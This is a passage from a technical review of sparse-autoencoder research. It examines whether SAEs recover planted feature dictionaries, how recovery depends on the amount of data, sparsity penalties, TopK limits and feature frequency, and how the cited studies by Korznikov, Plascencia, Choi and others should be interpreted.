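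Replacing the SAE's encoder with FISTA, while keeping the SAE's dictionary, mostly didn't improve the codes. With 5,000 samples and ten active features, the code correlation was between about 0.15 and 0.4 with either method. DL-FISTA, which learned its own dictionary, reached 0.75 to 0.95 where it worked. Correcting the lengths of the SAE's decoder columns made no difference either, so the problem is their directions. Keeping the SAE's choice of active latents and recalculating only their strengths made the codes worse at 5,000 samples, because the SAE had chosen the wrong latents.

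The preprint concludes that the dictionary is the bottleneck, but the abstract in the August 2026 proceedings of the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. In that abstract, Barin-Pacela and colleagues attribute the failures to the one-pass encoder and report that per-sample inference helps substantially on new combinations, even with a dictionary from an SAE. The preprint's appendix still has traces of this view, describing the hybrids as closing part of the gap.

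The two accounts differ partly over how large an improvement must be to count. FISTA's result depends on its penalty λ, which was 0.1 in the main comparison. Barin-Pacela and colleagues also tried values from 0.001 to 2 and found that about 0.5 was best for most SAEs. At m = 5,000, this value raised the code correlation for ReLU and JumpReLU from about 0.25 to 0.4, while the oracle reached 0.95. Better inference therefore closed about a fifth of the gap to the oracle, which fits the preprint's conclusion better.

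The λ sweep can't rule out the SAE's own penalty as a cause, though, because it changes only how FISTA computes codes from the dictionary. The dictionary still comes from an SAE trained with a penalty of 0.0001.

Barin-Pacela and colleagues establish that replacing the encoder after training is too late, because the finished dictionary is already bad, but they don't show what made it bad. The original encoder could still be the cause, since a poor encoder can spoil the dictionary during training, as the results of O'Neill and colleagues suggested. Barin-Pacela and colleagues seem to accept something similar when they write that the fault lies in amortising dictionary learning, as opposed to amortising inference.

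Making the encoder more powerful during training doesn't fully solve the problem either. One test used three features in a plane and trained on two of the three possible pairs. An encoder with an extra layer of 256 units recovered the features almost perfectly on those two pairs, but on the third it represented every sample with combinations from training. Per-sample sparse coding recovered all three pairs because it computes a sparse code for each sample separately instead of using a mapping learned in training.

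### A head start for dictionary learning

Two other tests used parts of the SAE as a starting point. One kept the SAE's dictionary and started FISTA from the SAE's codes. After 100 iterations, the result was the same as when FISTA started from zero. The results had to match because the problem is convex, so this test mainly checks the software. For TopK, starting from the encoder's codes saved a little work when FISTA ran for only one to ten iterations.

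The other test started DL-FISTA from the SAE's decoder. With 100 features, it then needed fewer rounds of dictionary updates than from a random dictionary. From the TopK decoder, DL-FISTA began at a code correlation of 0.87 on new combinations and reached 0.94 within five rounds. From a random dictionary, it began at 0.30 and took about 50 rounds to reach 0.94. The ReLU and JumpReLU decoders saved between 20 and 50 rounds. The SAE and random starts ended at the same score, so starting from the SAE's decoder did not trap the algorithm in a worse solution.

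The SAE dictionaries were therefore partway to the true dictionary, and a different training procedure could recover the rest from the same data. For a small dictionary, this is the best evidence that the data contained enough information, and it suggests that the SAE's loss or its optimisation limited recovery. Consistent with this, the decoder cosines rose during training and then levelled off too early, with no sign that the SAE found the right directions and then drifted away from them. At 5,000 features or more, the decoder was no better than chance and, as expected, the head start disappeared.

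### Two different results for TopK

TopK doesn't fit the general conclusion. In the dictionary test with 100 features, its decoder cosine was 0.93, compared with about 0.36 for random directions, and about 90% of its columns were close to a planted direction. The code correlation with its decoder was 0.87, nearly as good as DL-FISTA's. But in the sample sweep, with the same number of features, TopK never scored above 0.45.

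The most obvious explanation is that the two numbers come from different ways of finding the codes. DL-FISTA starts by running FISTA on the dictionary it is given, so the 0.87 probably comes from FISTA with the TopK decoder, while the scores in the sample sweep come from TopK's own encoder. If so, the encoder is the bottleneck for TopK at this size, and the paper's main conclusion is wrong for the one SAE that learned a good dictionary. Nelson and colleagues found the same pattern on a larger problem.

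A rough calculation supports only half of this explanation, that an encoder with a good dictionary should select many wrong latents in a single pass. Suppose an encoder has all 100 true directions, measures the sample along each of them and keeps the ten largest results. The active features interfere with each measurement by about √(10/(3 × 47)), or 0.27, which is large compared with an average strength of 0.5. On average, the encoder keeps between five and six features that are present and between four and five that aren't, for a precision of about 0.56, compared with TopK's measured 0.49.

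But the same calculation gives a code correlation of about 0.7, because the missed latents belong mostly to faint features, which contribute little to the correlation. A slightly imperfect dictionary would lower this somewhat, but is unlikely to bring it down to 0.45. The SAE in the sample sweep was therefore probably worse than the one in the dictionary test, perhaps because the training settings differed. The preprint's results for larger dictionaries are also unclear. According to the main text, TopK's advantage vanishes at scale, but according to one caption in the appendix, the decoder cosine is above 0.9 at every size.

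For ReLU, the weak penalty is enough to explain the flat sample curve. For TopK, another experiment on an apparently identical problem shows that an SAE can learn most of the dictionary. So although the flat curve is good evidence that more data doesn't fix a badly trained SAE, it is poor evidence that SAEs in general can't use the data.

### More data on a real language model

On real activations, feature recovery changes with the amount of training data. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on 5, 25 and 50 million activation vectors from language models, with one vector for each token (a word or piece of a word). Because the true dictionary is unknown, they used SAEs of the same design trained on 500 million vectors as the reference.

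They matched latents one to one, once by their encoder directions and once by their decoder directions. A latent counts as shared only if both matchings pick the same partner and both cosines exceed 0.7. The percentage of shared latents rose with the amount of data in every model they tested:

| Language model | SAE | 5 million | 25 million | 50 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | BatchTopK | 2.2% | 16.9% | 28.9% |
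| Gemma-2-2B | ReLU | 28.4% | 41.1% | 47.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | BatchTopK | 1.1% | 8.8% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | ReLU | 18.6% | 25.2% | 29.5% |
| Pythia-160M | BatchTopK | 1.7% | 8.4% | 14.9% |
| Pythia-160M | ReLU | 23.5% | 29.1% | 32.2% |

Reconstruction levelled off much earlier. Ghosh and colleagues measured how much of the model's ability to predict text remains when the SAE's output replaces the original activations. For a BatchTopK SAE on Gemma-2-2B with about 16,000 latents, 80 of them active, the score was 0.979 after 5 million tokens, 0.985 after 25 million and 0.987 after 500 million. Stopping at 25 million tokens based on this score alone would have left about five in six latents without a close counterpart in the reference. Scores for how well a verbal description fits a latent went up in some settings and down in others.

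The SAE trained on 5 million tokens did much better than chance. Its matched decoder cosines averaged 0.454, whereas random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions would get less than 0.1. For two thirds of its latents, the encoder and decoder matchings gave the same partner. But this agreement is only weak evidence that two latents represent the same feature. In one such pair, with cosines around 0.5, the smaller run's latent responded to medical terms and its partner to mathematical expressions and code.

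The rising percentages measure agreement with another SAE, which may itself be wrong, so they are not the recovery curve that the synthetic SAEs lacked. Ghosh and colleagues prove that training on a fixed fraction of the data gives the same features in the limit of unlimited data, provided that training finds the best solution and that only one set of features achieves it. These conditions failed for the ReLU SAEs on planted dictionaries.

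The percentages also lack a ceiling for comparison. SAEs that differ only in their random start can share as little as 30% of their latents, so 29% might be close to the ceiling or far below it. The SAEs in this study seem to have had the same random start, because two of the three example pairs have the same position in both SAEs, which would be extremely unlikely otherwise. A shared start raises the ceiling and could also inflate the scores, since latents that barely moved during either run would still match.

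Training time may also be confounded with data volume. Ghosh and colleagues say they kept the number of training steps fixed and used each selected activation only once. These descriptions seem incompatible, because at 2,048 activations per step, 5 million activations last about 2,400 steps and 500 million last about 244,000. If each activation was used only once, the smallest run ended before its sparsity penalty finished its planned 5,000-step warm-up, and some of the improvement attributed to more data would come from longer training.

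## A dictionary with 32 times more features than dimensions

Some of the SAEs in the sample-count sweep may have done poorly because their sparsity penalty was too weak. Korznikov and colleagues avoided this problem by matching their SAEs' size and sparsity to the data. They planted 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 active per sample, and trained SAEs with 3,200 latents, also with an average of 20 active. They chose 32 features per dimension because SAEs for language models often have 32 or more latents per dimension, while many earlier synthetic tests had about two. The higher ratio makes the problem much harder, and slightly too hard for the L1 method to decode the samples even with the true dictionary.

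### Equal and unequal frequencies

The directions are uniformly random unit vectors. The strength of an active feature is drawn from a log-normal distribution with a median of 1, so active features are rarely weak. Features fire independently, and Korznikov and colleagues set their frequencies in two ways.

In the equal-frequency data, every feature fires in one sample out of 160. In the long-tailed data, feature frequencies range from 10^(−5.5) (about one sample in 316,000) to 10^(−1.2) (about one in 16), with the logarithm of each frequency drawn uniformly at random. Both kinds of data have about 20 active features per sample.

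Korznikov and colleagues don't report how many synthetic samples they used to train their SAEs. The training details in their paper, including a budget of 500 million tokens, are for SAEs on language models. The sample ratio P/m is therefore unknown, which makes the results harder to explain.

### TopK against the rest

The table shows how many planted features had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with their nearest latent.

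| SAE | Equal frequencies | Long-tailed frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK | 3 of 3,200 | 297 of 3,200 (9%) |
| JumpReLU | 3 of 3,200 | 225 of 3,200 (7%) |
| Matryoshka | 0.03% | 7–9% |

The best of 3,200 random directions has a cosine of only about 0.35 with a given feature, so chance doesn't explain TopK's success. The 0.8 threshold is lenient, though, and TopK might do worse under Plascencia's threshold of 0.95.

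Korznikov and colleagues originally put the TopK result in an appendix, and the abstract of their February 2026 preprint said that SAEs in general recover only 9% of features. Their abstract for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning limits the claim to three of the four designs. The correction is important because recovery is clearly possible even with a one-pass encoder and a very crowded dictionary.

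### What 67% explained variance is worth

BatchTopK and JumpReLU each found three features and explained about 67% of the variance in the equal-frequency data. Korznikov and colleagues take this as a sign that SAEs can learn alternative representations that reconstruct the data well, but a rough calculation suggests that these SAEs had barely learned anything.

Suppose the 3,200 decoder columns are still random. The encoder measures the sample along each column, keeps the 20 largest results and multiplies them all by one constant. These 20 columns have an average cosine of about 0.28 with the sample, and their squared cosines add up to about 1.61. If each column is weighted by its cosine, their sum has a length of 1.61 along the sample, plus leftovers at right angles to it with a squared length of about 1.47. With the best constant,

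explained variance ≈ 1.61² / (1.61² + 1.47) ≈ 0.64

So an untrained dictionary would already explain about 64% of the variance, and 67% is only slightly better. Explained variance, like cosine similarity, needs to be compared with a chance level.

The language-model experiments support this estimate. When Korznikov and colleagues froze the decoder columns of a BatchTopK SAE at random directions, it explained 43% of the variance in layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and 27% in Llama-3-8B. The same calculation gives 41% and 30% for these models. When they let the columns turn but kept each one's cosine similarity to its random starting direction at 0.8 or higher, the figure for Gemma rose to 79%, close to the normal SAE's 85%.

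### Does a hard limit explain the split?

TopK activates exactly 20 latents for every sample, while the other three designs only have to average 20. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's simpler activation rule may be more stable on this kind of data. One possible reason is that the hard limit leaves fewer ways to reconstruct the data.

Some theory supports this. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, study inputs that are sums of at most k planted features. If the inputs cover every combination of k features richly enough, and the feature directions are far enough from redundant, no other dictionary of the same size can reproduce every input exactly with at most k features each. A smaller dictionary would need at least 2k features for some inputs. There is no such guarantee when only the average number of features is limited.

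But the theorem is about exact reconstruction, and the SAEs that failed were far from reconstructing the data exactly. TopK's limit of 20 active features also doesn't fit the data. The number of active features per sample has a standard deviation of about 4.5, and more than 40% of samples have over 20, so TopK can't represent those samples exactly even with the right dictionary. BatchTopK, which Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024) introduced in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, should handle this variation better.

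Stronger evidence against the idea that the hard limit rules out alternatives comes from Korznikov and colleagues' runs on SynthSAEBench, where features are correlated:

| SAE | Active latents | Explained variance | Mean best-match cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 20 | 0.90 | 0.64 |
| BatchTopK | 20 | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| TopK | 100 | 0.95 | 0.83 |
| BatchTopK | 100 | 0.89 | 0.49 |

BatchTopK reconstructed clearly worse than TopK, so it had not found an alternative dictionary as good for reconstruction as the true one. A limit on the batch permits every code that a limit on each sample permits, so a better solution was very likely available to BatchTopK. The problem seems to be that training failed to find it, not that many dictionaries reconstruct equally well. This fits the suggestion that TopK is more stable.

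Interference would make the search hard on the equal-frequency data. Even if an encoder already had all 3,200 true directions, only about a third of the 20 latents it picked would be correct. The true dictionary therefore has a much smaller advantage over a random one than it would have with perfect codes, and an SAE can stay near its random start with only slightly worse reconstruction. Korznikov and colleagues saw something similar on Gemma. After 5% of training, a JumpReLU SAE had an explained variance of 0.80, against 0.86 at the end, although most of its decoder columns had hardly changed direction.

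The split also disappears on Tang and colleagues' much less crowded benchmark, where BatchTopK and TopK both recovered about 85% of the features. So a hard limit isn't necessary for recovery, though it may make the search easier when features interfere strongly. It also seems to help in a small toy model from Bal's (2026) *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, where TopK with four active latents recovered every represented feature, while an SAE with an L1 penalty scored 0.77. But the L1 penalty also shrinks the codes, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the limit.

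Another possible cause, the "activation lottery", probably doesn't explain this failure. *Distribution-Aware Feature Selection for SAEs* (2025) uses the term for rare but strong features crowding out the others when BatchTopK picks the largest values in a batch. Here, all the planted features have the same distribution of strengths, and JumpReLU failed just as badly although its latents don't compete across a batch.

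### A separate threshold for every feature

When all features are equally common, each appears in the training data about equally often, so they can all become learnable at around the same number of samples. When feature frequencies have a long tail, the number of samples needed differs from feature to feature, because the SAE learns a feature's direction mainly from the samples in which it fires, and a rare feature fires in few of them.

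Suppose, purely for illustration, that an SAE has to see a feature fire 1,000 times to learn it.

| Feature | Fires once in | Firings in 1 million samples | Samples needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common in the long tail | 16 | 63,000 | 16,000 |
| Any in the equal-frequency data | 160 | 6,250 | 160,000 |
| Middle of the long tail | 2,200 | 450 | 2.2 million |
| Rarest in the long tail | 316,000 | 3 | 316 million |

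On the equal-frequency data, this SAE would find nothing before about 160,000 samples and nearly everything soon after. On the long-tailed data, if it needs n firings and has seen P samples, the fraction of features it has learned is

(log₁₀(P/n) − 1.2) / 4.3

as long as this lies between 0 and 1. Each tenfold increase in data adds another 23% of the dictionary. With n = 1,000, a million samples are enough for 42% of the features and ten million for 65%. The recovery curve is a straight line against the logarithm of P, even though each feature on its own has a sharp threshold. A gradual curve on long-tailed data is therefore no evidence against a sharp transition. (Choi and colleagues' Zipf-distributed data raise the same issue at other sizes.)

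The results fit this picture fairly well, since almost all the features the SAEs found were among the most frequent. If the 297 features BatchTopK found are exactly the 297 most frequent, its cutoff is about one firing in 40 samples. On the same assumption, the cutoff is one in 32 for JumpReLU and one in 1,100 for TopK. Matryoshka fits less well, because it found slightly more features of middling frequency than BatchTopK and JumpReLU did but missed some of the most frequent ones.

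These cutoffs also explain the equal-frequency results. Every feature in that test fires once in 160 samples, which is too rare for BatchTopK and JumpReLU but easily common enough for TopK. The contrast between 99.9% and almost nothing may exaggerate the difference between the designs, because the test happened to use a frequency between their cutoffs. On the long-tailed data, where frequencies vary widely, TopK can learn features about 28 times rarer than BatchTopK can.

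If so, BatchTopK might begin to recover the equal-frequency features with roughly four times as much data. This assumes that both experiments used the same number of samples and that a feature's threshold depends only on how often it fires. A sweep over P would easily test this prediction, but Korznikov and colleagues report only one result for each design and kind of data.

### Why the rare features stay missing

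Learning rare features reduces an SAE's loss very little. In the long-tailed data, the most frequent 9% of features account for about 60% of all firings. An SAE that finds only these already achieves much of the 71% explained variance that Korznikov and colleagues measured for BatchTopK and JumpReLU. The 43% of features that TopK found account for almost 99% of firings, so the other 1,800 or so features hardly affect its reconstruction error.

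Peng and colleagues derive a similar preference in SAEs that are too small for the whole dictionary. Under their assumptions, an SAE whose loss is within a constant factor of the best possible loss learns the most prevalent features, and it adds less prevalent ones as it gets wider. The SAEs of Korznikov and colleagues had a latent for every feature, including the rare ones, but still behaved like much narrower SAEs.

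It is also unclear whether the data contained too little information. Even the rarest feature fires about three times in a million samples. By the counting argument, about two firings would be enough to determine its direction if the learner already knew all the other features, since each sample leaves about 80 numbers for determining the direction's 100 entries. It may still be difficult to work out which samples contain the rare feature.

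Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026) show in *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* that ordinary gradient training learns a feature's direction more slowly the less often the feature fires. They prove that rescaling the gradient steps by the Fisher information, which measures how much a change in the parameters changes the model's probability distribution, gives rare and common features the same local learning rate. Their method, BeFOND, uses this rescaling and also replaces the one-pass encoder with repeated inference on each sample.

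On synthetic data, BeFOND detected rare features with few misses or false alarms, and it needed far fewer training samples than the SAEs. It also needed far fewer than versions of itself that used ordinary gradient steps, so better inference can't be the only reason for its advantage. SAEs probably miss at least some long-tail features because of current training methods, and a better method could find those features without more data.

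## A grid of 165 settings with no full recovery

Plascencia used the original SAE design, a ReLU encoder with an L1 penalty, which none of the SAEs tested on the crowded dictionary had. Of 3,500 such SAEs trained on 256 planted features in 64 dimensions, none recovered the whole dictionary. They reconstructed the data almost perfectly, but from mostly wrong directions. The experiment is good evidence that such a failure is possible, but the sparsity penalties were probably too weak for this data, so it is much weaker evidence that ReLU SAEs can't recover the dictionary.

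### A test for merged features

In *Math for AI safety*, Levine (2026) invites mathematicians to work on open problems from a public repository called MAIS. Levine seeded the list with problems that one AI model drafted and another audited. One problem is to determine when the dictionary that minimises an SAE-like loss contains the true directions, and when it instead merges features that tend to fire together. The classical uniqueness theorems don't settle this, because they assume that the combinations of active features are well spread.

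The L1 penalty can favor merging two features into one latent. Suppose a child feature, such as "dog", fires only when its parent, "animal", does. If their directions are perpendicular and both fire with strength 1, two separate latents have a total activity of 2. A single latent along the diagonal reconstructs the same sample with an activity of √2, or about 1.41. For one such pair, the MAIS agenda proves that the best dictionary has one latent for the parent and one for the joint direction, so the child's own direction is missing.

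Problem O43 in the repository restates the question as an experiment for larger dictionaries and specifies the data, loss, optimiser and definitions of success and failure. Plascencia preregistered an implementation and published the code.

The generator sorts the 256 features into 128 pairs. A fraction γ of the pairs are nested, and the features in the rest fire independently. The parent in a nested pair fires in one sample out of 32. Its child fires only if the parent does and a second one-in-32 draw succeeds, so it fires in one sample out of 1,024. The mean number of active features therefore falls from 8 without nesting to about 4 when every pair is nested.

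Each SAE has unit-length decoder columns and no decoder offset. It minimises

½|x − x̂|² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + z_M)

The grid has eleven values of γ, five penalties λ from 0.0001 to 0.01, and three widths M of 128, 256 and 512. That makes 165 settings, each with 20 random starts. The possible outcomes are:

- **Recovery:** every planted feature has a latent of its own with a cosine of at least 0.95.
- **Merging:** a latent lies within a distance of 0.05 of a weighted sum of two planted directions, with both weights at least 0.1, and its cosine with each of the two is at most 0.9.
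- **Splitting:** at least two latents have a cosine of 0.95 or more with the same planted feature.

Only latents that fire on at least one of 65,536 new samples can count as merged or split.

The test for merging is much stricter than the test for recovery. A latent counts as recovered if it is within 18 degrees of its feature, but it counts as merged only if it is within 3 degrees of the plane of its two features. A latent that blends a parent and child but also picks up a little of several other features doesn't count as merged, so the absence of merges is weaker evidence against such blending than it seems.

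### What the SAEs learned

Plascencia first followed the specification exactly, using all 262,144 training samples for every update. Twenty SAEs took 10 to 17 hours to train, so this part of the experiment covers only ten settings, nine with 256 latents and one with 512. None of the 200 SAEs achieved full recovery, and none had a merged latent.

Full recovery of 256 features is a very demanding criterion. An SAE that had a 99% chance of finding each feature independently would find them all only about 8% of the time. Korznikov and colleagues' TopK SAE, which found 99.9% of its features, would also fail this test. But Plascencia's SAEs were so far from full recovery that a more lenient criterion would hardly change the conclusion.

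The table gives averages for the settings where half the pairs are nested. The true codes there have about six active features.

| Penalty λ | Latents M | Median best cosine | Features with a cosine of at least 0.90 | Features matched at 0.95 | Active latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 256 | 0.47 | 2 | 0.0% | 80 |
| 0.0003 | 256 | 0.51 | 10 | 0.1% | 75 |
| 0.001 | 256 | 0.57 | 15 | 0.1% | 78 |
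| 0.003 | 256 | 0.73 | 23 | 0.5% | 115 |
| 0.01 | 256 | 0.58 | 0 | 0.0% | 122 |
| 0.001 | 512 | 0.71 | 34 | 3.6% | 120 |

The directions did better than chance, which would give a typical cosine of about 0.35, but most were still far from any feature. At least one match appeared in 44 of the 200 SAEs, so Plascencia's conclusion that no latent was close to any feature is slightly too strong. About 185 of the 215 matches came from the single setting with 512 latents.

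Reconstruction was excellent all the same. At worst, the error was about 0.1% of the variance.

The SAEs' codes were much too dense. Plascencia describes them as 10 to 28 times denser than the true codes, but the figure of 10 compares the fractions of latents active in dictionaries of different sizes. By count, the wide SAE had about 120 active latents when six features were present, or 20 times as many. The figure of 28 comes from fully nested data, where the SAEs had slightly fewer active latents than usual but only about four features were present.

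Codes also became denser at the higher penalties, even though the penalty is meant to make them sparser. The L1 penalty grows with total activity, so a hundred faint latents can incur a smaller penalty than a few strong ones. Plascencia counts a latent as active above 10⁻⁸, so some of the activity may be too faint to matter.

Among the penalties tested, 0.003 gave the best directions at matched width. Doubling the width helped more with exact matches. At a penalty of 0.001, it raised the matched fraction from 0.1% to 3.6%, or from less than one feature to about nine. It also raised the median cosine by 0.14, of which chance explains only about 0.03. Five of the 20 wide SAEs split one feature across two latents, while nearly all the other features had no good match.

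### Longer training and smaller batches

Plascencia checked two ordinary explanations for the failure, using the setting with a penalty of 0.003, matched width and half the pairs nested.

Stopping training too early probably doesn't explain the incomplete recovery, at least in the setting tested with longer training. Going from 200,000 to 400,000 updates raised the median cosine only from 0.727 to 0.729. About 23 features still had a cosine above 0.90, and about one was above 0.95. These results don't rule out improvement with even more training.

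The other explanation is the unusual optimisation method. People normally train SAEs on small random batches, and the noise from this sampling might help training escape a bad solution. Plascencia repeated the training with the same random starts and the same optimiser, Adam, but used batches of 4,096 samples. The median cosine reached 0.739 after about 60,000 updates and then stopped rising. Training was 64 times faster, but recovery was no better.

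The faster method ran the entire grid, another 3,300 SAEs, in about 30 hours. Again, no SAE recovered all the features, and no features merged. The 1,100 SAEs with 128 latents had too few to recover all 256 features, so only the other 2,200 are a test of full recovery. The highest average matched fraction was 4.6%, with 512 latents, a penalty of 0.001 and no nesting. Some features split with 512 latents, but never in more than 30% of the SAEs in a setting.

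Plascencia calls the result a "diffuse phase", meaning nearly perfect reconstruction, very few matched features and codes about ten or more times too dense. All the random starts in a setting led to much the same result, so it is clearly reproducible. But "phase" suggests a boundary with some other phase, and the grid doesn't contain one. Every SAE trained on the same planted dictionary, at one size, so the experiment can't show whether a boundary would sharpen as the problem grows. Another random dictionary of the same size would probably give similar results, because its directions would overlap about as much.

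### Why the wrong dictionary can have the lower loss

The theorem about merging assumes the best possible code for every sample. For a decoder W, that gives the sparse-coding loss

F(W) = average over samples of the minimum over z of ½|x − Wz|² + λ(z₁ + … + z_M)

An SAE's loss G replaces this minimum with the code its encoder produces. For the same decoder, G is never lower than F, and it equals F only if the encoder finds an optimal code for essentially every sample. The dictionary with the lowest F may therefore have a high G.

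Plascencia's SAEs did not produce optimal codes, even for the dictionaries they learned. In 64 dimensions, an optimal L1 code never needs more than 64 active latents, but these SAEs averaged 75 to 123. Nelson and colleagues say that the recovery guarantees that are useful in practice apply only to optimal codes.

In a rough calculation without nesting, a sample has eight active features with an average strength of 1.5, so the true code has a total activity of 12. The SAE with two opposite latents along each perpendicular axis reconstructs everything without any planted direction, but its total activity is about 27. At a penalty of 0.01, the planted dictionary with its true codes therefore has a much lower loss than the opposite pairs, 0.12 compared with 0.27.

 

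But a one-pass encoder can't produce the true codes. Here the other active features shift each of its measurements by about 0.54, compared with feature strengths of 1 to 2. Even with the planted dictionary and a well-chosen threshold, the encoder leaves roughly 10% to 20% of each sample's squared length unexplained. This adds about 1 to 2 to the loss, several times the total loss of the opposite pairs. The ranking therefore reverses under the SAE's loss, and a dictionary with no correct directions gets a lower loss than the planted one.

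The trained SAEs fell between these two extremes, since their directions were better than chance. At the highest penalty, though, 45% to 48% of the latents were active on a typical sample, close to the 50% that opposite pairs would give. Plascencia has published trained SAEs from this experiment, so it would be easy to check whether their latents form opposite pairs.

Weak penalties and the one-pass encoder would then jointly cause the failure. Other causes are possible. Plascencia notes that the theorem covers only two features, that the training set is finite, and that training may have missed a better solution that the encoder could have used.

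### Stronger penalties and TopK

By the same rough calculation, the planted dictionary would start to have the lower loss at a penalty of around 0.1, ten times the highest value in the grid. In the 2022 maps, Sharkey and colleagues found good recovery at penalties equivalent to about 0.02 to 0.2 after converting to Plascencia's loss and stronger features, and the whole grid is also below that range. Their data was much less crowded than Plascencia's, so the range may not transfer exactly.

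ReLU SAEs can recover almost all of a dictionary with four features per dimension. Choi and colleagues did this with an SAE that explained only 66% of the variance, as one would expect if a one-pass encoder is less accurate when the learned directions are correct.

The main evidence against this explanation is that the directions got worse when the penalty rose from 0.003 to 0.01. Plascencia suggests that the L1 penalty may be responsible because it shrinks the codes. This shrinkage would be tiny in an SAE with the correct directions, where a penalty of 0.01 lowers a feature of strength 1 by only 1%, but it could matter more when the code consists of 120 faint activities. A decline at the last of five values also doesn't show what happens at ten times that value.

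Extending the grid to a penalty of about 0.3 would show whether the penalties were too weak. If recovery appears as reconstruction gets worse, weak penalties caused the diffuse regime. If the cosines keep falling until the latents die, ReLU SAEs have a more basic problem with this data.

TopK would also test the explanation. One set of opposite pairs needs about 64 active latents, so an SAE limited to eight couldn't use this solution. If TopK also failed, a weak penalty could not be the reason. The limit would have to match the true number of active features as nesting increases, because a limit set too low can itself reward mixing.

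Starting an SAE from the planted dictionary would also help show why recovery is incomplete. If training moved the SAE away from that dictionary, the cause would be the loss. If the SAE stayed there and had a lower loss than the other SAEs, the cause would be the search from random starts.

### Nesting was a weak test of merging

Nesting had little effect. In the minibatch grid, the best matched fraction was 4.6% without nesting and 4.5% with every pair nested. The full-batch comparison was unlikely to show an effect because it used only the highest penalty, at which almost no features were found at any level of nesting.

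Nesting also changes how often features fire. A child appears about 256 times in the training data, compared with 8,192 times for an independent feature, which should make it harder to learn. But samples also contain fewer active features, which reduces interference, so the two effects could cancel. Plascencia proposes a control that keeps these frequencies but removes the parent–child dependence.

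Merging would have saved little in any case. A nested parent and child fire together no more often than two independent features do; nesting only removes the child's appearances without its parent. Even with all 128 pairs nested, only about one pair fires together in every eight samples, so replacing every child with a joint direction would save less than 2% of the true codes' total activity. According to *Sparse but Wrong*, when features have equal strength and the limit on active latents is tight, an equal blend of two features beats the correct direction if they fire together more than half as often as the first fires alone. In Plascencia's nested pairs, the parent fires alone 31 times for every time the child joins it. A child that fired half the times its parent did would be a much stronger test.

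## Recovery as the planted dictionary widens from 4 to 16 times the dimension

ReLU SAEs can recover nearly all of a planted dictionary when the sparsity penalty suits the data, but not when the dictionary is too large. Choi and colleagues kept the dimension fixed and planted four dictionaries, the largest with four times as many features as the smallest. None of the six SAE designs they tested recovered the largest one. Their own slower method recovered all four from the same number of samples, so the SAEs didn't fail for lack of data.

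### Four dictionaries in 768 dimensions

The planted dictionaries have 3,072, 6,144, 9,216 and 12,288 features, or 4, 8, 12 and 16 times the dimension. About 60 features fire in each sample, mostly with strengths close to 1. Each SAE has one latent per planted feature. Choi and colleagues trained each one for five passes over a million samples and repeated every run from three random starts.

Interference stays at a standard deviation of about 0.3 as the dictionary widens, because the dimension and the number of active features are fixed. But each feature fires less often, once in 51 samples in the smallest dictionary and once in 205 in the largest. The number of samples per feature falls from 326 to 81.

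Choi and colleagues also adjusted the sparsity of most designs to the data. They chose the ReLU penalty separately for each setting, and for the TopK family they tried limits of 60, 90 and 120 active latents and kept the best. The penalty in Plascencia's grid was probably far too weak, but this tuning makes that a less plausible explanation for the results here.

The table gives the mean decoder cosine, with one-to-one matching, when all features are equally common. Random directions would score about 0.14.

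| Method | 3,072 features | 6,144 | 9,216 | 12,288 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.78 | 0.37 |
| TopK | 0.98 | 0.81 | 0.23 | 0.18 |
| BatchTopK | 0.98 | 0.76 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| Matryoshka | 0.82 | 0.35 | 0.19 | 0.17 |
| Matching pursuit | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.18 |
| iSAE | 0.86 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| ConSDL (Choi and colleagues' method) | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

Nelson and colleagues' iSAE combines their signed version of TopK, which allows negative values, with a penalty that discourages different sparse codes from giving nearly the same reconstruction. Allowing negative values can't help much on this data because every strength is positive.

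At 12,288 features, the TopK SAE explained 40% of the variance. By the calculation used earlier for Korznikov and colleagues' SAEs, a dictionary of random directions of this size would also explain 40%, so this SAE had learned almost nothing.

### What four points say about sharpness

The matching-pursuit SAE drops from 0.99 to 0.17 between two adjacent points, where the number of features increases by 50%. This could be a threshold, but the curve could have almost any shape between those points. The experiment also keeps the dimension and the number of active features fixed, so it can't test whether the drop gets steeper as the whole problem grows. The measurement ratio, the density and the sample ratio all change together along these curves, so the curves can't show which of the three matters.

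The recovery curves drop at different dictionary widths for different SAE designs. With 9,216 features, the ReLU SAE still scores 0.78, while TopK is close to chance. If the data alone set the limit, every method would drop at the same width.

Recovery seems to drop because the larger dictionary is hard to find from a random start. An SAE that already had it could probably use it reasonably well. By a rough calculation, when a one-pass TopK encoder is given all the true directions, about three quarters of the 60 latents it picks are correct with 3,072 features, and about two thirds with 12,288. This small decline doesn't explain in any simple way why the decoder cosine falls from 0.98 to 0.18.

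Neither crowding nor rarity can fully explain TopK's score of 0.23 on the 9,216-feature dictionary, which has 12 features per dimension, each firing once in 154 samples. Korznikov and colleagues' dictionary was more crowded, with 32 features per dimension, and its features were slightly rarer, each firing once in 160 samples, yet TopK recovered 99.9% of them.

One possible explanation is the difference in dimension. With 100 dimensions, the random latent nearest to a feature starts at a cosine of about 0.35, compared with 0.14 with 768, so training starts closer to the true features. Another possibility is that Choi and colleagues stopped too early. They trained their SAEs for about 39,000 updates on batches of 128 samples, and a feature in the largest dictionary appeared only a quarter as often during training as one in the smallest. They chose five passes to reduce the risk of undertraining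 but did not report any longer runs. Training TopK on the 9,216-feature data for ten times as long would test this and take little compute.

### When some features are much more common

Choi and colleagues repeated these experiments with features that fire at unequal rates. A feature's probability of firing is proportional to 1/rank^β, so β = 0 makes all features equally common and β = 1 gives the steepest imbalance. With 12,288 features and β = 1, the six most common features fire in every sample and the rarest fires in about one in 2,000, which is still nearly 500 times in the million samples.

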